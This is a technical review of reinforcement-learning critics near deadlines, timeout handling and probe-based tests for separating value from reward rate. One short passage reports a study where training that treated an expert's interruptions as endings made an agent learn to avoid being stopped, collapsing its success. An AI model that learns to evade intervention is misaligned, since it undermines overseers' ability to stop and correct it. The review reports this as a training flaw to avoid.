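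We can't infer much from either result about whether a critic's value estimate falls as the deadline approaches. In the pole task at γ = 0.99, changing how timeouts are treated raises the value estimate of an agent without a clock from 91 to 100. The estimate would be flat over time in both cases, and the agent's performance might well be the same.

Some recent work avoids the decline on purpose. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) treats the rewards missing after an artificial time limit as a source of bias, and lets episodes run past the nominal limit until the missing rewards are negligible. With rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.99, keeping the error below 1 takes 459 extra steps. In a steady task, the values predicted by a critic trained on these returns would stay almost flat up to the nominal limit. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via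 Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) describes a related bias in robotics, where scoring every timed-out attempt as a failure makes a policy look worse than it is. It reduces this bias by bootstrapping.

Labelling an interruption as an ending can also change what an agent does. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an expert can stop the agent mid-episode. When training treated each stop as a real ending, the agent learned to avoid being stopped above all else and its success rate collapsed, even though the additional reward used for this training was always zero. The paper instead treats the stop as an interruption and keeps the next state in the critic's update.

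### Later agents with a clock

In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), how training handles time limits follows from the task. The robots learn to keep walking, with regular resets to expose them to new terrain. The critic does not receive the episode time, so it cannot predict the resets. Training therefore adds the estimated future reward whenever an episode times out.

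Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022), in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, changed the task so that a four-legged robot had to reach a target within six seconds and received its main reward only in the last second. Both actor and critic received the time left, so the researchers removed timeout bootstrapping, and training became more stable. They also used larger batches and shorter episodes than before, so the gain may not come from this change alone. Because the main reward comes at the end, the critic's value estimates should not fall steadily towards the deadline.

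The deadline affected the robot's behaviour. If the rewarded period at the end was too short, the robot learned to jump or lean towards the target at the last moment. Movement carried penalties, and discounting made later penalties count for less, so the agent did best to wait and then run. To counter this, Rudin and colleagues added a penalty for standing still far from the target.

After training, they also fed the robot a constant in place of the time left and kept the target three metres ahead of it. The robot walked continuously, which it had never done in training, and walked faster when the constant was smaller. Its pace thus depended on the clock input rather than on how many steps had passed.

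An agent can receive the time as an input without having a deadline. In *Optimal control of the future via prospective learning with control* (2025), the foraging agent's actor and critic both receive the time because the environment changes. The agent learns in a single run without resets, and every update bootstraps from the next state, so nothing in this set-up should make its value fall at a particular time.

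If there is a real deadline, training can directly constrain the critic's value at that time. *Boundary-aware Reinforcement Learning for Hypercube State Spaces via Deterministic Policy Gradient* (2026) uses a critic that takes time as an input and adds a training penalty equal to the average squared difference, over randomly chosen states, between the critic's output at the deadline and the known final payoff. With a final payoff of zero, this penalty would determine the value v₀, which combining a clock input with timeout bootstrapping leaves undetermined.

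*Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) trains an agent to manage financial risk over a fixed number of periods. The training instead works backwards, starting with the critics for the last group of periods. Because the critics' estimates can grow large over many periods, the method also shifts them down at regular intervals. A researcher looking for a decline in these estimates would have to add the shifts back first. *Timely Machine* (2026) trains language models by reinforcement learning, with feedback on the time used and a reward that depends partly on finishing within a limit.

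### One value function per horizon

An agent can also learn a separate value for each number of remaining steps. De Asis and colleagues do this with fixed-horizon temporal-difference learning, which trains each value on the value for the next shorter horizon, using the formula in the previous section. The one-step value depends only on the next reward, so it can settle first. It then provides a stable target for the two-step value, and so on up to the longest horizon.

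No value function in this method bootstraps from itself, which removes a feedback loop that can make ordinary temporal-difference learning diverge. De Asis and colleagues tested the method on Baird's counterexample, a seven-state task designed to cause divergence. It converged consistently over 1,000 runs with horizons of up to 100 steps. They also trained a neural network with 64 horizons to land a simulated spacecraft. The network improved more steadily than a standard deep Q-learning agent, which diverged immediately when trained without discounting.

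Each of these values covers a fixed number of future steps, so it does not count down by itself. In a steady task with a reward of 1 per step and no discounting, the 64 outputs are always 1, 2, 3, up to 64. The landing agent chooses its actions using the longest horizon, which always covers the next 64 steps. To make its value follow a deadline, the agent would have to switch to the next shorter horizon after each step.

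Probe results from such a network are hard to interpret. Subtracting the value over h − 1 steps from the value over h steps gives the expected reward at a single future step, apart from discounting. All the landing network's outputs are linear functions of the same hidden layer, so a linear probe on that layer could recover both state value for any horizon and reward per step, although none of these signals has to change as a deadline approaches.

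### Agents trained to predict the end

Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and Taylor (2019), in *Terminal Prediction as an Auxiliary Task for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to estimate how close they were to the end of the episode. They gave an actor-critic network an extra output that shared all earlier layers with the actor and critic. The target for this output at step i was i/N, where N was the average length of the last 100 episodes, so it rose from 0 to 1 over an episode of average length. Using the episode's actual length instead meant waiting until the episode ended, and brought no significant improvement.

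The extra output was meant to help the network learn useful features when rewards are rare. Kartal and colleagues tested the method with three random seeds on six Atari games, a two-legged walking task and a small version of the bomb-laying game Pommerman. It did better than the same algorithm without the extra output in most of the Atari and walking tasks and about as well in the rest, and it learned faster in Pommerman. Many of these episodes end when the agent fails or wins, so the output predicts when the episode is likely to end under the agent's current behaviour, which is not always a known deadline.

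Such training gives the network a signal of time left that is independent of reward. In a steady task with a fixed length of N steps and no discounting, state value is rN(1 − i/N), a linear function of the same target. A probe for value could therefore use the predicted time left, and its output would fall exactly as expected even if the network did not represent value.

### How software separates timeouts from endings

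Whether a critic's value estimates fall as time runs out may depend on how the software reports the end of an episode. Gym, OpenAI's widely used library of training tasks, used to return a single flag, "done", when an episode ended. Since version 0.26, Gym and its successor Gymnasium have returned two flags. "Terminated" means that the task itself has ended, and "truncated" means that something outside the task, such as a practical time limit, has cut it short. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* recommends a training target of the reward plus γ times the next state's value, dropping the second term only if the episode has terminated.

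The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* post explains that many programs had treated truncated episodes as real endings. In July 2022, only one of the first four search results for a deep Q-learning tutorial handled truncation correctly. In a steady task with no clue to the time, the critic's estimate is flat at a compromise value under the older code and at the value of the endless task under corrected code.

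*rl-triton* (2026), a library of fast routines for computing such targets, makes the same distinction. It uses zero as the next value after a termination. After a truncation, the program has to supply the next value separately because the next entry in its stored data belongs to a new episode.

Under these conventions, a time limit that is part of the task counts as a termination, and the Farama Foundation says the agent's observations must then include the time remaining. Gymnasium has a component that adds the current time step to the observations, but the library's pole-balancing task still reports its 1,000-step limit as a truncation. An agent trained on that task with this component and the recommended target would receive the time step but still bootstrap at the timeout, so its critic's value estimates would probably stay flat. For the estimates to fall as the deadline approaches, the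 experimenter also has to make the task report its time limit as a termination.

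## How to test a decoded signal with a deadline

Suppose a researcher has a probe whose output looks like an agent's reward rate. In a steady task, the probe could just as well have picked up state value. If the agent knows its deadline and its critic's value estimate falls as that deadline nears, the researcher can check whether the probe's output falls too. The full test has six steps:

1. Train a time-aware agent on a task with steady reward, varying the reward rate and the time limit between episodes.
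2. Check that the critic's value estimate falls towards the deadline while the agent's behaviour and reward per step stay the same.
3. Record the network's activations and fit a linear probe for reward rate, using only steps far from any deadline.
4. Freeze the probe's weights and read its output as the deadline approaches.
5. Move the deadline in the middle of some episodes and read the output again.
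6. Change the activations along the probe's direction and see whether the agent's choices change as predicted.

It is established practice to test probes on held-out episodes, compare them with probes fitted to shuffled labels, and change activations to see what happens. Neuroscientists also fit probes at one moment and test them at others. Using a deadline to tell value from reward rate is an idea inferred from the theory in the earlier sections, as are the numerical predictions below.

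### The agent and the task

Pole balancing suits the test because reward and behaviour stay steady. The researcher could draw the reward per step (1, 2 or 3) and the time limit (200 to 1,000 steps) independently for each episode. The agent must be able to find out both, or its value estimate cannot depend on them.

If time limits vary between episodes, the researcher should scale the time-left input by the longest limit, not by each episode's own limit. Otherwise the midpoint of the scale would mean 100 steps left in a 200-step episode and 500 in a 1,000-step episode.

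The reward rate can also be an input, but then a probe may just recover a copy of that input. The test is more informative if the agent has a memory and must infer the rate from the rewards it has received.

Where the recording is made also matters. A critic's output is usually a weighted sum of its last hidden layer, in which case a linear probe of that layer can always recover the value estimate. Finding the estimate in the actor, or in a memory that the actor and critic share, would be more interesting. An actor that only balances a pole needs neither value nor reward rate, so it may contain neither if it has its own network.

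Before fitting any probe, the researcher should check that the critic's value estimate falls along the curve the theory gives for its discount factor, in proportion to the reward per step. If the estimate stays flat, the training rule may be the cause, and the researcher cannot run the test on that agent.

### The trap of fitting the probe at every time left

If the rate probe is fitted on all the recorded steps, including those near the deadline, a flat output is poor evidence of a reward-rate signal. The rate label is the same however much time is left, so the fit favours weights that make the output flat, regardless of what the network represents.

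*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example of how this happens. One recording channel contains a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another contains only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the brain signal exactly, so the two channels have weights of equal size even though the second contains none of the brain signal.

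With a deadline, a probe can likewise decode the reward rate even though no unit represents it. Suppose one unit in the network holds the logarithm of state value and another holds the logarithm of the time left. Without discounting, value is the reward rate r times the time left k, so subtracting the second unit from the first gives log r. A probe with weights of 1 and −1 does this subtraction, and its output stays flat until the deadline.

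A linear probe can cancel much of the time left even without logarithms. Suppose the two units hold rk and k themselves, for reward rates of 1, 2 and 3 and every time left from 1 to 100 steps. The best linear probe for the rate is

2 + 0.0149(rk − 2k)

and it accounts for 75 per cent of the variance in reward rate. In the richest task, its output falls from 3.49 with 100 steps left to 2.01 with one step left. In the poorest, it rises from 0.51 to 1.99. Averaged over the three tasks, it is exactly 2 at every time left, so a plot of the average would show a perfectly flat line. The researcher has to plot each reward rate separately to see the outputs converge. In a real network, a probe has many more units to combine and can cancel the time left more completely.

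A flat output from such a probe therefore shows only that the reward rate can be computed from the activations, not that the network computes it.

Haufe and colleagues recommend converting a probe's weights into an activation pattern by multiplying them by the covariance matrix of the activations. The pattern indicates how strongly each unit varies with the probe's output, and it can differ greatly from the weights. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, compared weights and patterns for 150 probes on two language models and found a median cosine similarity of 0.30 for one model and 0.23 for the other.

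In the logarithm example, the pattern is positive for the value unit and zero for the time-left unit, as long as every reward rate occurs equally often at every time left. This correctly shows that the time-left unit does not carry the rate. But state value varies with reward rate, so the pattern cannot show whether the value unit represents state value or reward rate.

### A frozen probe

The way around the trap is to fit the probe where there is nothing to cancel. At γ = 0.99, with 500 or more steps left, value stays within 0.7 per cent of its plateau. A probe fitted on those steps can use either a value signal or a reward-rate signal, but the time left does not help it. The researcher then keeps the weights fixed and applies them to later steps. For a task that pays 2 per step, the output should be:

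| What the probe picked up | 500 steps left | 100 steps left | 10 steps left | 1 step left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward rate | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| State value | 1.99 | 1.27 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Both, with equal weight | 1.99 | 1.63 | 1.10 | 1.01 |

The outcome in the last row is a realistic possibility. If the network has both signals and the researcher scales all units to the same variance, the usual penalty on large weights splits the weight between them, so the output falls about halfway.

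If the agent does not discount, the researcher can instead fit the probe only on data from a fixed time before the deadline, say 500 steps, when value is exactly 500 times the reward rate. If the probe picked up value, its output then falls in a straight line as the deadline approaches.

A frozen probe's output can also change because the network encodes the same quantity differently at different times. *The representational dynamics of task and object processing in humans* uses temporal generalisation, which trains a classifier on brain activity at one time point and tests it at all the others. If the classifier still works at another time point, the two share a similar format, but if it fails and the noise is stable, the format has changed. *Evidence for a deep, distributed and dynamic code for animacy* applies the method to a deep network. Classifiers fitted to early activations worked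 only at neighbouring time steps, while those fitted to later activations worked over a wider window but failed on earlier activations.

One way to tell a change of format from a fall in value is to compare agents with different discount factors. The fall in a value signal should come much closer to the deadline at γ = 0.9 than at γ = 0.99, but there is no obvious reason for a change of format to follow that pattern.

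The other comparison uses an agent that receives the time left but whose critic's value estimate stays flat because of timeout bootstrapping. A probe that decodes value should also stay flat. If its output falls anyway, the clock input is probably affecting the probe in some other way.

### Value, reward rate and time left in one regression

A signal's correlation with a single quantity is weak evidence of what the signal encodes. For example, across reward rates of 1, 2 and 3 and every time left from 1 to 100 steps, with no discounting, state value correlates at 0.55 with reward rate and 0.77 with time left. A unit that correlates at 0.55 with reward rate may therefore be a perfect value signal.

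The reward rate has a variance of 0.667 and the time left has a variance of 833.25. Value, the product of the two, has a variance of 5,588.7. Reward rate alone accounts for 30 per cent of the variance in value, and time left alone for 60 per cent. The remaining 10 per cent comes from their interaction, because each remaining time step adds more value when the reward rate is higher.

It is better to fit all three terms at once to the signal s:

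s = b₀ + b₁r + b₂k + b₃rk

Only b₁ is non-zero for a pure reward-rate signal, only b₂ for a countdown, and only b₃ for a pure value signal. As a precedent from neuroscience, *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* uses a single regression to predict dopamine activity from value estimates, average reward rate and the direction of movement.

The product term is essential because a network that adds a reward-rate signal to a countdown can produce 50.5r + 2k − 101, which correlates at 0.95 with value although it contains no product. The two differ sharply at the deadline. With one step left, the true values in the three tasks are 1, 2 and 3, while the sum gives −48.5, 2 and 52.5. Plotted against time left, the lines for value meet near zero at the deadline, while the lines for the sum stay parallel.

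Some researchers subtract the mean from each variable before the regression. The coefficients for a pure value signal are then 50.5 for reward rate, 2 for time left and 1 for the product, so a non-zero coefficient for reward rate in this regression does not indicate a separate rate signal.

With discounting, the regression should use (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ) instead of k. The choice of steps also matters more. Over a whole 1,000-step episode at γ = 0.99, value and reward rate correlate at 0.86 because most steps lie on the plateau. Sampling more from the last 200 steps makes the two easier to separate.

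A simpler check compares pairs of steps with equal value. Without discounting, a task that gives a reward of 1 per step with 100 steps left has the same value as one that gives 2 per step with 50 left. From the first to the second, a value signal should stay the same, a reward-rate signal should double, and a countdown should halve.

### Predictions for five signals

Several other quantities change as a deadline approaches. The theory gives these predictions:

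| Signal | Less time left | A richer task | Deadline moved later mid-episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| State value | Falls | Higher, in proportion to the reward rate | Jumps up, by more in a richer task |
| Running average reward | Level | Higher, after a delay | No change |
| Countdown of steps left | Falls | No change | Jumps up, equally in all tasks |
| Count of elapsed steps | Rises | No change | No change |
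| Uncertainty about remaining reward | Falls | Depends on how the reward varies | Jumps up |

If a decoded signal falls as the deadline approaches, that is weak evidence that it represents value. Countdown and uncertainty signals also fall, and so does the output of any probe that gives negative weight to elapsed time.

Varying the reward rate separates value from a countdown of the steps left. With 50 steps left and no discounting, value is 50 in a task that pays 1 per step and 150 in a task that pays 3, but the countdown is 50 in both. If the experiment uses only one reward rate, value and the countdown are proportional, so no analysis can separate them.

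Separating value from uncertainty takes more care. If the task gives exactly the same reward at every step and the agent knows it, the agent has no uncertainty about the total. If each step instead gives a reward of 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the standard deviation of the remaining reward is √(kp(1 − p)), where k is the number of steps left. With 100 steps left, raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 increases value from 50 to 90 but lowers the standard deviation from 5 to 3. Tripling the size of each reward would triple both value and the standard deviation, so changing the probability of reward separates them better.

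### Moving the deadline

In episodes of fixed length, elapsed time and time left always add up to the same number, so their correlation is −1. Varying the length weakens the correlation but doesn't remove it. If half the episodes last 100 steps and half last 300, the correlation over all steps is −0.51.

Moving the deadline during an episode changes the time left without changing the elapsed time. Suppose an episode has a limit of 200 steps, and at step 100 the researcher extends it to 300. The time left jumps from 100 to 200 steps. Without discounting, value jumps from 100 to 200 in a task that pays 1 per step and from 300 to 600 in one that pays 3. The running average of reward should not change. A signal that jumps when the deadline moves cannot be a count of elapsed steps, and if the jump is three times as large in the task that pays 3, the signal cannot be a simple countdown either.

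If the agent discounts future reward, either the old or the new deadline has to be close for the move to change value much. At γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 per step, extending the time left from 500 to 1,000 steps raises value only from 99.3 to 100, while extending it from 10 to 200 steps raises it from 9.6 to 86.6.

An unexpected extension of the deadline may also produce a brief reward prediction error, which *The dopamine circuit as a reward-taxis navigation system* defines as the difference between experienced and predicted reward. In temporal-difference learning, this error is large and positive for one step, then returns to about zero. A value signal stays high and then resumes its fall, so the researcher should read the signal for several steps after the extension to tell the two apart. The paper also describes the nearest precedent for this manipulation, in which Kim and colleagues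 changed animals' speed in virtual reality and teleported them as they approached a reward.

Training should include some episodes in which the deadline moves. An agent with memory that has seen only fixed deadlines may rely on its own count of steps and ignore the new time left. The moves should be rare, and the deadline should move earlier as often as later and by the same amount. Otherwise, an agent that does not discount would learn to expect more or less time than its clock input indicates, and its value estimate would reflect that before any move.

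### Checks on the probe

Steps from the same episode resemble each other and, in this test, share a reward rate, so the researcher should assign whole episodes to either fitting or testing. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, does this with recordings from agents that see the time remaining, using 70 per cent of the episodes for fitting and 30 per cent for testing. Mehrafarin and Konstas do the equivalent with chains of reasoning from language models. Because each episode has only one rate, 100 episodes of 1,000 steps contain only 100 independent rate labels, and a linear probe on a network with 128 units has enough weights to fit almost any 100 labels.

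A probe that has merely memorised a number for each task can still succeed on held-out episodes of the same tasks. If tasks with rewards of 1, 2 and 3 look different, the probe can recognise each task and output the matching number. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed a check for this problem. They fitted probes to predict parts of speech from a language model's activations. For comparison, they assigned each word a random label, kept it the same wherever the word occurred, and fitted the same kind of probe to those labels. They called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity.

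A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on parts of speech and 71.2 per cent on the random labels, a selectivity of 26 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Its slightly higher accuracy on the real task may therefore reflect its ability to memorise. Reducing the hidden layer to ten units raised the selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy, while dropout, a common way of restraining such probes, did not help. In their 2026 review, Barez and colleagues still present control tasks as a check on probes.

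For the deadline test, the researcher can assign a random reward rate to each recognisable task and fit a second probe to those false labels. With only three tasks, the second probe will probably do as well as the first, which would mean the design is too weak. The researcher can fix this by using one task that always looks the same, drawing the reward per step from many values, and holding out some of those values for testing.

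Another shuffle controls for the time left. In Mehrafarin and Konstas's data, the predicted label was more common early in a chain of reasoning than late, so a probe could score well by recognising position alone. They shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, which preserved how common the label was at each position but removed any other link between labels and activations. Probes fitted to the shuffled labels scored 0.55, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while probes fitted to the real labels on the same model scored 0.84. In the deadline test, the researcher would shuffle the reward-rate labels among steps with the same time left. If a probe fitted to the shuffled labels does better than chance, reward rate and time left are not independent in the recordings, perhaps because the richer episodes were also longer.

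A continuous quantity such as reward rate should be scored by the size of the probe's error rather than by accuracy. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles the targets ten times, divides the real probe's error by the mean error on shuffled targets, and subtracts the result from 1. Suppose the rates are 1, 2 and 3. Shuffled targets might give a mean error of 0.67, about the same as always guessing 2. If the real probe's average error is 0.1, the score is 0.85.

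A probe for time left also needs a countdown as a baseline. *How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) uses one that takes an estimate from the network once, at the start, and subtracts one at each step. A probe that does no better than this countdown gives no evidence that the network updates its estimate along the way.

### Changing the signal inside the network

A probe can decode a quantity that the agent never uses. To test whether the agent uses it, the researcher changes the activations along the decoded direction while the agent acts. Allchin does this, checks whether the agent's preferred action changes as predicted, and compares the effect with that of a same-sized change in a random direction. On one task, the probe recovered the state well, but in two of the five trained agents, changing the activations along the probe's direction had no more effect than changing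 them in a random direction.

The pole task is poorly suited to this test because no choice in it depends on value or reward rate. One could add a rare, one-time offer of a bonus for ending the episode early. Without discounting, the agent should accept any bonus larger than the total reward it would get by continuing. With a reward of 1 per step, the smallest acceptable bonus is about 40 with 40 steps left and about 20 with 20 left.

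Changing a value signal should have a different effect from changing a reward-rate signal. Adding 10 to a value signal raises the smallest acceptable payment by 10, however many steps are left. If the network instead computes value from a reward-rate signal and the time left, adding 0.25 to the rate signal raises that payment by 10 with 40 steps left but only by 5 with 20 left. The researcher should therefore make offers with different numbers of steps left.

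In the logarithm example, pushing the activations along the probe's weights both raises the value unit and lowers the time-left unit, so the effect on behaviour would be hard to interpret. Mehrafarin and Konstas instead built their directions from differences between the mean activations of two groups, and these directions closely matched the activation patterns of their probes. For the deadline test, the two groups could be steps with the same time left but reward rates of 1 and 2. The difference between their means also gives a natural size for the push.

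Merzouk and colleagues changed the length of a language model's answers with such a push, but they note that this does not show that the model uses the signal when left alone. To test that, they suggest removing the natural activity along the direction, or copying activations from one run into another. In the deadline test, one could copy activations from a step with 100 steps left into a step with 10 left, and see whether the agent starts to refuse payments it would otherwise accept.

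### Reading the results

If the frozen probe's output falls along the predicted value curve at every reward rate, and jumps in proportion to the reward rate when the deadline moves, that is strong evidence that the probe picked up state value. The network may also have a reward-rate signal, because either signal would have worked equally well on the steps used to fit the probe.

If the probe's output stays level, differs between reward rates and does not change when the deadline is moved, while the critic's value estimate falls in the same episodes, the probe is not decoding value, a countdown or elapsed time. The decoded signal could still be a copy of an input, a label for the task or a prediction of the next reward. Changing the reward mid-episode helps narrow this down. If the reward rises from 1 to 3 and each update of a running average closes one hundredth of the gap, the average takes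 69 steps to reach 2, whereas a copy of an input changes at once. A task in which the reward varies from step to step can separate a prediction of the next reward from the long-run average.

An output that falls by the same amount at every reward rate suggests that the probe is also picking up the time remaining. One that falls partway, and in proportion to the reward rate, suggests a mixture of value and reward rate. If the output falls only in the last few steps, when the agent's behaviour also changes, reward rate and value could both explain the fall. Moving the deadline will not distinguish them if it also changes the behaviour, so the test would then need a task in which behaviour stays steadier near the end.

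The probe may also fail however much time is left, but the network could still hold the quantity in a form that a linear probe cannot read. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) trained a small network on modular division, with a nonlinear output stage instead of the usual linear one. In some runs, the network was right about 95 per cent of the time, while a linear probe on the same activations was right only about 20 per cent of the time.

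## Recordings inside trained control and game-playing agents

A brief search of preprints found no study that probed an agent for reward rate under a known time limit, although a wider search might find one. The closest studies recorded activity inside agents that forage, solve puzzles, keep time or control robots. Each includes only some parts of the deadline test.

### Foraging agents and the decision to leave

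Patch foraging is a task from biology in which food comes in patches that run down as the animal eats. Eric Charnov's marginal value theorem (1976) says the best time to leave a patch is when its reward rate has fallen to the average for the whole environment, including travel time. An agent that follows this rule needs the average reward rate or a proxy for it, so patch foraging is a natural place to look for a reward-rate signal.

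Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, built a simulated world with two patches. The first step in a fresh patch earns 1/30, and the reward shrinks by about 1 per cent with each further step. Steps outside the patches earn nothing. When the agent enters one patch, the other returns to its full reward. If travel between patches takes 50 steps, then by the theorem the agent should leave after about 86 steps, when the patch's reward has fallen to the environment's average of about 0.014 per step. If travel takes 100 steps, it should leave after about 115.

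Episodes lasted 3,600 steps. At each step, the agent received its previous action and reward, along with the type, colour and distance of nearby objects from a simulated laser scanner. The colour of a patch showed how much reward it had left. The input included no clock. A recurrent layer of 256 long short-term memory (LSTM) units gave the agent a memory. Wispinski and colleagues trained twelve agents, three at each of four discount factors, and varied the distance between patches from one episode to the next.

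The trained agents stayed in a patch for 122 steps on average, and stayed longer when the patches were further apart. They left 15.8 steps later than the optimum given by the theorem. Discounting favors staying longer, because the reward from a fresh patch comes only after the journey. Wispinski and colleagues therefore calculated a second optimum that accounts for each agent's discount factor. They simulated staying one more step and leaving at once, each followed by 5,000 steps of regular foraging, to find the point where the two choices had equal value. The agents left an average of only 0.9 steps later than this optimum, with a standard error of 2.8. This average is small partly because opposite errors cancelled out, as the agents stayed too long at the two shortest distances and left too early at the longest.

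This result suggests that the agents based their decisions on value rather than reward rate. An agent can reach the discounted optimum by comparing the value of staying with the value of leaving, without separately estimating the reward rate. The agents with the highest discount factors also came closest to the original theorem, as expected if rescaled value serves in place of the rate.

### A possible reward-rate threshold

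Wispinski and colleagues then examined the recurrent units of a single agent over 3,790 patch visits, and they report consistent results in several other agents. They looked for evidence accumulation, in which a signal climbs during a visit and triggers departure at a threshold. One example unit behaved much like this. Among visits at the same patch distance, its activity climbed faster before early departures than before late ones, and it ended at a similar level in most cases.

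When the patches were further apart, the activity covered a larger range between entry and exit but climbed no more slowly. The agent behaved as if its threshold had risen. A higher threshold would be the right response to a lower reward rate, and Wispinski and colleagues cite earlier theories in which a running average of past rewards sets the threshold. Their agent has a memory and receives its previous reward as an input, so it could compute such an average.

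The evidence that it does so is weak. The correlation between activity range and patch distance was 0.25, so distance accounted for about 6 per cent of the variance from visit to visit. Moving the patches apart also lengthens the journey and lowers both the reward rate and state value at the same time. The agent could set its threshold from the distance itself, which the scanner can measure.

Doubling every reward would help narrow down what the signal represents. The best time to leave a patch would stay the same, because the patch's reward rate and the average reward rate would both double. A signal of distance or leaving time should therefore not change, while a reward-rate signal or a value signal should double. The experimenter would need a deadline to tell those last two apart.

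The foraging study cannot supply this comparison. Its agents had no clock, and when an episode ended during a patch visit, Wispinski and colleagues reasonably excluded that visit from every analysis because it had no leaving time. But visits averaged 122 steps, so at γ = 0.99 the exclusion removes much of the period in which a deadline's effect would show.

Adding a clock and keeping the last visit would create a problem, because the agent's behaviour would change near the end. For example, an agent that does not discount might face a 50-step journey after spending 86 steps in a patch. With 100 steps left, it can earn about 1.3 by leaving and 0.9 by staying. With 60 steps left, those figures are about 0.3 and 0.6, so it should stay in the dwindling patch until the end. Over a 3,600-step episode, however, about 97 per cent of this agent's fall in value would happen before the last 100 steps,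 while it was still making regular journeys. The experimenter would have to average over whole journeys and visits, because the reward per step falls within every visit.

*World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues, 2025) compared PPO with DreamerV2, which learns a model of its environment and trains on imagined experience. The task was a flat, two-dimensional version with 1,500-step episodes. The DreamerV2 agent left patches close to the time the theorem recommends, while the PPO agent stayed much too long. The researchers attribute the difference to the learned model. However, they tuned neither method and compared both with the undiscounted form of the theorem, so the discount factors may explain part of the gap.

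Fonseca and colleagues also made a two-dimensional map of 20,000 internal states of the DreamerV2 agent and coloured each state by its value. The high-value states were those in which the patch was still rich. Immediate reward is also high in these states, so a map coloured by reward might have looked similar. They did not test for a reward-rate signal, and their agent had no clock.

DreamerV2 would be a convenient agent for a deadline test. It has separate outputs for the predicted reward at each imagined step and the predicted value of each imagined state, so an experimenter could check, before fitting any probe, that only the value falls as a deadline approaches.

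### A value probe in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) fitted linear probes to the internal activity of an agent trained to play it. One probe reproduced the output of the agent's critic, accounting for 97.7 to 99.7 per cent of the variance, depending on which of the network's three recurrent layers it used.

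Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that this probe may be indirectly counting the squares the agent has yet to step on. The game's rewards make this plausible. Each step gives a reward of −0.1, placing a box on a target gives 1 and finishing the level gives 10. When only the last box remains, the number of steps left almost completely determines the value. At the agent's discount factor of 0.97, the value is about −0.1 with 50 steps left, 7.5 with ten and 10.9 with one.

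Two other results fit this explanation. A separate probe predicted the movements of boxes up to 50 steps ahead with more than 90 per cent accuracy, so the network holds a plan that a count could be based on. The value probe worked nearly as well when Taufeeque and colleagues averaged the activity over all the squares of the board, explaining 95.2 to 99.5 per cent of the variance. Averaging preserves a count of marked squares but discards their positions. Probes applied to one square at a time explained much less of the variance, 41 to 79 per cent.

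The study therefore includes a successful value probe and a check against the critic, but it does not separate value from time left. Time left here means the number of steps until the agent solves the puzzle, which depends on its own plan. The agent saw only a picture of the board, not the actual time limit, which Taufeeque and colleagues drew at random from 91 to 120 steps for each training episode.

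These recordings couldn't reveal a reward-rate signal either, because the agent loses 0.1 on nearly every step of every level. Varying this penalty between episodes, and showing it to the agent, would help with both problems. If the penalty rose to 0.2, the value with 50 steps to go would fall from −0.1 to −2.7, while a count of the remaining steps would still be 50.

### When an agent could know a hidden deadline

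An agent without a clock can still know a deadline if it can measure time for itself. Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues tested this ability in *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents* (2019), using a task from research on monkeys and people. The agent sees two cues flash on a screen, 10 to 100 frames apart. It must then wait for the same length of time before moving its gaze to a target. It receives a reward only if the two intervals are close enough in length.

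Agents with an LSTM memory learned to do this almost perfectly, including for intervals that were not in their training. The main pattern in their memory activity rose steadily from the first cue to the second, then fell back to its initial level over the same amount of time.

The rising part of this pattern is unlikely to be a value signal. The intervals varied in steps of ten frames, and all lengths were equally common. While the agent waits for the second cue, each passing frame brings the reward closer but also rules out shorter intervals, so the agent should expect a longer wait after the cue. These effects nearly cancel. The expected time to the reward stays between 100 and 110 frames, so the value of the trial should be roughly level while the count climbs. After the second cue, the agent knows exactly how long it has to wait. Value then rises as the count falls, so the recordings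 cannot distinguish value from the count in this part of the trial.

To the surprise of Deverett and colleagues, the agents without memory also learned the task, though more slowly and less accurately. They moved their gaze along one fixed path after the first cue and switched to another when the second cue appeared. They used the position of their gaze on the screen to track how much time had passed. A pole-balancing agent without a clock could conceivably do something similar, for instance by letting the cart drift slowly in one direction.

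Deverett and colleagues trained an agent whose LSTM kept its random initial weights, and it learned the task as well as the ordinary agent did. A recurrent network can therefore carry usable information about elapsed time before any training. If a probe decodes the time remaining from a trained agent, the researcher should fit the same probe to an untrained copy to see how much of the signal was present before training.

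An agent can keep time with an oscillation instead of a count. In *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent* (2025), Pednekar, Garrido and colleagues trained separate LSTM agents to mark every second, third, fourth or fifth frame of a video. In the agent that marked every fourth frame, most memory units rose and fell once every four steps. It kept time equally well with other videos, including a blank one, so it did not depend on cues in the picture. An oscillation that repeats every four steps shows where the agent is within the current interval, but by itself it cannot show how many intervals remain before the episode ends.

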